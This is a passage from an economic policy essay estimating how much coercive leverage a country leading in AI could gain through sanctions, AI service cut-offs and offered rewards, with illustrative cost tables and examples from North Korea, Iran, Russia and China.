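Growth gives a leader more power over another country only if that country buys from it, sells to it or deals with firms that do. In a hypothetical example, foreign supplies make up 20 percent of a target's costs, and the leader's share of those supplies matches its share of world output. With an elasticity of substitution of 2, the exposure formula implies that a leader with 25 percent of world output could raise the target's costs by 6 percent, and a leader with 72 percent could raise them by 29 percent. If foreign supplies made up only 5 percent of the target's costs, the larger leader could raise those costs by only about 7 percent. If the target bought nothing from the leader, a cut-off would not raise its costs.

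A leader cannot easily outgrow a rival and make it dependent at the same time. The leader Davidson describes has to withhold its best technology to keep rivals from copying it, but to gain leverage, the leader has to sell them so much that they come to depend on its products. American power over North Korea shrank as isolation made the country less dependent.

The leader could sell old technology and keep the best for itself. But a target able to run its economy on old technology could probably also buy or copy it elsewhere.

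A leader with a larger economy would have more power over third countries. Suppose a bank in Mumbai earns $50 million a year from business with a leader that produces a quarter of world output. If that business grew in line with the leader's share, the bank would earn about $144 million a year from it once the leader produced 72 percent. The bank would be willing to give up almost three times as much other business to keep it. Secondary sanctions would therefore be more powerful, even against a target that never dealt with the leader.

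China could still hold out, because its government can order or compensate banks to keep serving a partner it wants to protect. China would lose more by doing this as the leader grew, and at some point the losses might outweigh the partner's value to it. We can't estimate that point from past sanctions.

In the record so far, hostile targets rarely gave way to sanctions, even though the typical sanctioning side's economy was about 105 times as large as its target's. But no database contains a leader with most of the world's output, so nobody knows whether size would matter more for such a leader.

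### Withholding AI services

A leader could also cut off access to AI itself. If firms used AI for half of their work, losing it would be far worse than losing access to foreign banks. The table applies the exposure formula with a cost share (β) of 0.5 to show how much a cut-off would multiply the target's costs.

| Leader's share of the target's AI | σ = 2 | σ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10 | 1.8 |
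| 0.95 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.80 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.50 | 1.4 | 1.1 |

With the same 95 percent share and a σ of 2, a financial cut-off raised costs by only 16 percent, because finance made up 5 percent of costs. A country whose costs rose 4.5-fold could afford less than a quarter of what it could before. The 4.5-fold estimate assumes that firms can cut back on AI as it becomes more expensive. If they needed as much as before, their costs would rise more than tenfold.

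A leader in AI could not do much economic damage today by cutting off another country's access. Sytsma puts worldwide spending on cloud computing infrastructure at about $410 billion a year, or 0.4 percent of world output. Even if all of that spending were on AI and a country bought 95 percent of its AI from the leader, a cut-off would raise the country's costs by only about 1 percent.

A hostile government would also anticipate the danger. Russia and China have built their own payment systems, though companies in both countries kept using dollars too. Governments that expect to be coerced will keep the leader's models out of their armies, banks and power grids. The countries most exposed to an AI cut-off would then be the leader's friends, who already give way to sanctions more often than its enemies do.

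A government that bans the leader's models as a precaution against a cut-off immediately imposes much of the same loss on its own economy. People who expect an AI leader to dominate can make a strong argument from this. If the leader's AI lets firms produce several times as much, the government must choose between depending on a rival and staying poor. Russia never faced such a hard choice over finance, because its firms could pay for most of what they needed without dollars.

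North Korea's government chose poverty, but a government that relies on a prosperous population might not. It could also take a middle course by buying some of its AI elsewhere. In the table, raising that share from 5 percent to 50 percent reduces the effect of a cut-off from 4.5-fold to 1.4-fold.

### How far behind the alternatives are

The best protection against a cut-off is another supplier. Some developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The leader cannot take back a downloaded copy. The best of these models have recently trailed the best closed ones by months.

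How much a delay of a few months matters depends on the speed of progress. Sytsma cites an estimate that better software doubles the effective computing power behind AI about every six months. If AI took over AI research, the doubling time might shrink to one or two months.

The next table gives a target's total costs after it loses the leader's models, as a multiple of its costs before. It assumes that the target switches at once to the best alternative, that each doubling doubles the work AI does per dollar, and that AI again makes up half of costs.

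| How far the alternative lags | Doubling every 6 months | Every 2 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 12 months | 2 | 8 | 64 |

At the current pace, an alternative model six months behind the leader's would protect the target from most of the loss in the 95 percent case. If only the leading country automated AI research, the same alternative would give almost no protection. The largest figures are probably too high, because doubling computing power does not double the useful work on every task, and progress that fast may not last long. The figures also depend on the target having enough chips to run the alternative. Export controls on chips could prevent that, so a leader would gain more from controlling both models and chips than from controlling only one.

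Evasion would be easy on a small scale but hard on a large one. In 2025, North Koreans used an American model under false names, although sanctions already barred their country from almost all business with the United States. A research group could do the same and use the model's answers to train its own. An economy that relied on AI for half its work could not hide that demand behind false accounts.

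### Offering gains instead of threats

The leader could also reward the target for giving way. Davidson expects very large gains from trade after AGI, because the leader would have abundant AI labour and other countries would have most of the factories, workers and raw materials. A leader with an economy eight times as large as today's could offer cheap energy, medicines or machines worth far more than any sanctions relief.

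The earlier cases give this approach some support, since the deals with North Korea in 2007 and Iran in 2015 both offered more than an end to financial pressure. Neither lasted, and the parties disagree about who was to blame.

The target has to believe that the rewards will keep coming, just as Iran had to believe in sanctions relief. In the earlier example, a programme worth $30 billion a year had a price of $75 billion a year when the promise had a 40 percent chance of holding. A leader with AGI could easily afford that. If the chance were 5 percent, the price would rise to $600 billion a year, which even a very rich leader might refuse to pay.

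Delivering benefits in stages, as in the North Korean deal, reduces the problem because neither side risks everything at once. A leader could also hand over something it cannot take back, such as the design of a new reactor, but would then have nothing left to withhold if the target broke its side of the bargain.

Rewards may work better on the target's customers. At the August 2026 discount, buying Russian crude would save India at most about $13 billion a year, and China about $18 billion. A leader with cheap AI services to sell could match India's savings fairly easily. If China also stopped buying, nearly 4 million barrels a day would need new buyers or leave the market. That is more than Iran was keeping off the market in November 2026. The leader would have to replace that oil or accept much higher prices. China also has reasons other than cheap oil for not wanting Russia to lose.

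A country that accepts a good offer can still refuse the next one, though that may be harder if the first offer gave it AI that its firms now need every day. A leader that wanted obedience might therefore do better to start with generous terms than with threats, and a wary government might refuse those terms for the same reason.

### What a larger lead could and could not change

Sanctioning governments have held back mainly because sanctions were expensive for them too. A leader that could make its own magnets, fuel and medicines would have less reason to do so. In the model used for China, reducing the pressure on the leader from 11 units to 3 would triple the concession, even though the target would suffer no more.

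A large lead in AI might also remove the kind of alternatives that let countries get around financial sanctions. Russia could switch from dollars to yuan because China's banks can do most of what American banks can. If one country had AGI and nobody else could come close for several years, a country cut off from it would have no equivalent to switch to. Whether that happens depends on how easily others could copy the leader's AI, the point about which Davidson is least certain.

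A lead in AI would do less to overcome an adversary's fear of later demands, because a stronger opponent gives it more to fear. In the earlier example, a government kept a programme worth $6 billion under sanctions that cost it $10 billion, because it expected conceding to cost another $5 billion in later disputes. If AI raised the cost of sanctions to $40 billion, the government would concede, unless the leader's new strength also raised the expected cost of later demands to more than $34 billion. Both costs would probably rise with the leader's power, and the record of sanctions doesn't show which would rise faster.

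In discussing how a trading bloc might hold together, Davidson suggests that AI could help countries make commitments they cannot later break. Such commitments would help a leader more than any extra pressure, since Iran's government had good reason to doubt American promises after 2018. Nobody has built such a tool, and a leader that wanted lasting control would have little reason to bind itself.

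Some targets would also face losses that no reward could make up for. Kim Jong Un's government believes that its nuclear weapons keep it in power, so an AI leader that wanted him to give them up would have to persuade him that he would be safe without them. Sceptics add that even a poor nuclear state can threaten terrible damage, so economic size does not protect the leader from it. The usual reply is that a country with most of the world's output would eventually find ways to destroy or intercept the weapons. That may be true, but it would mean using physical force.
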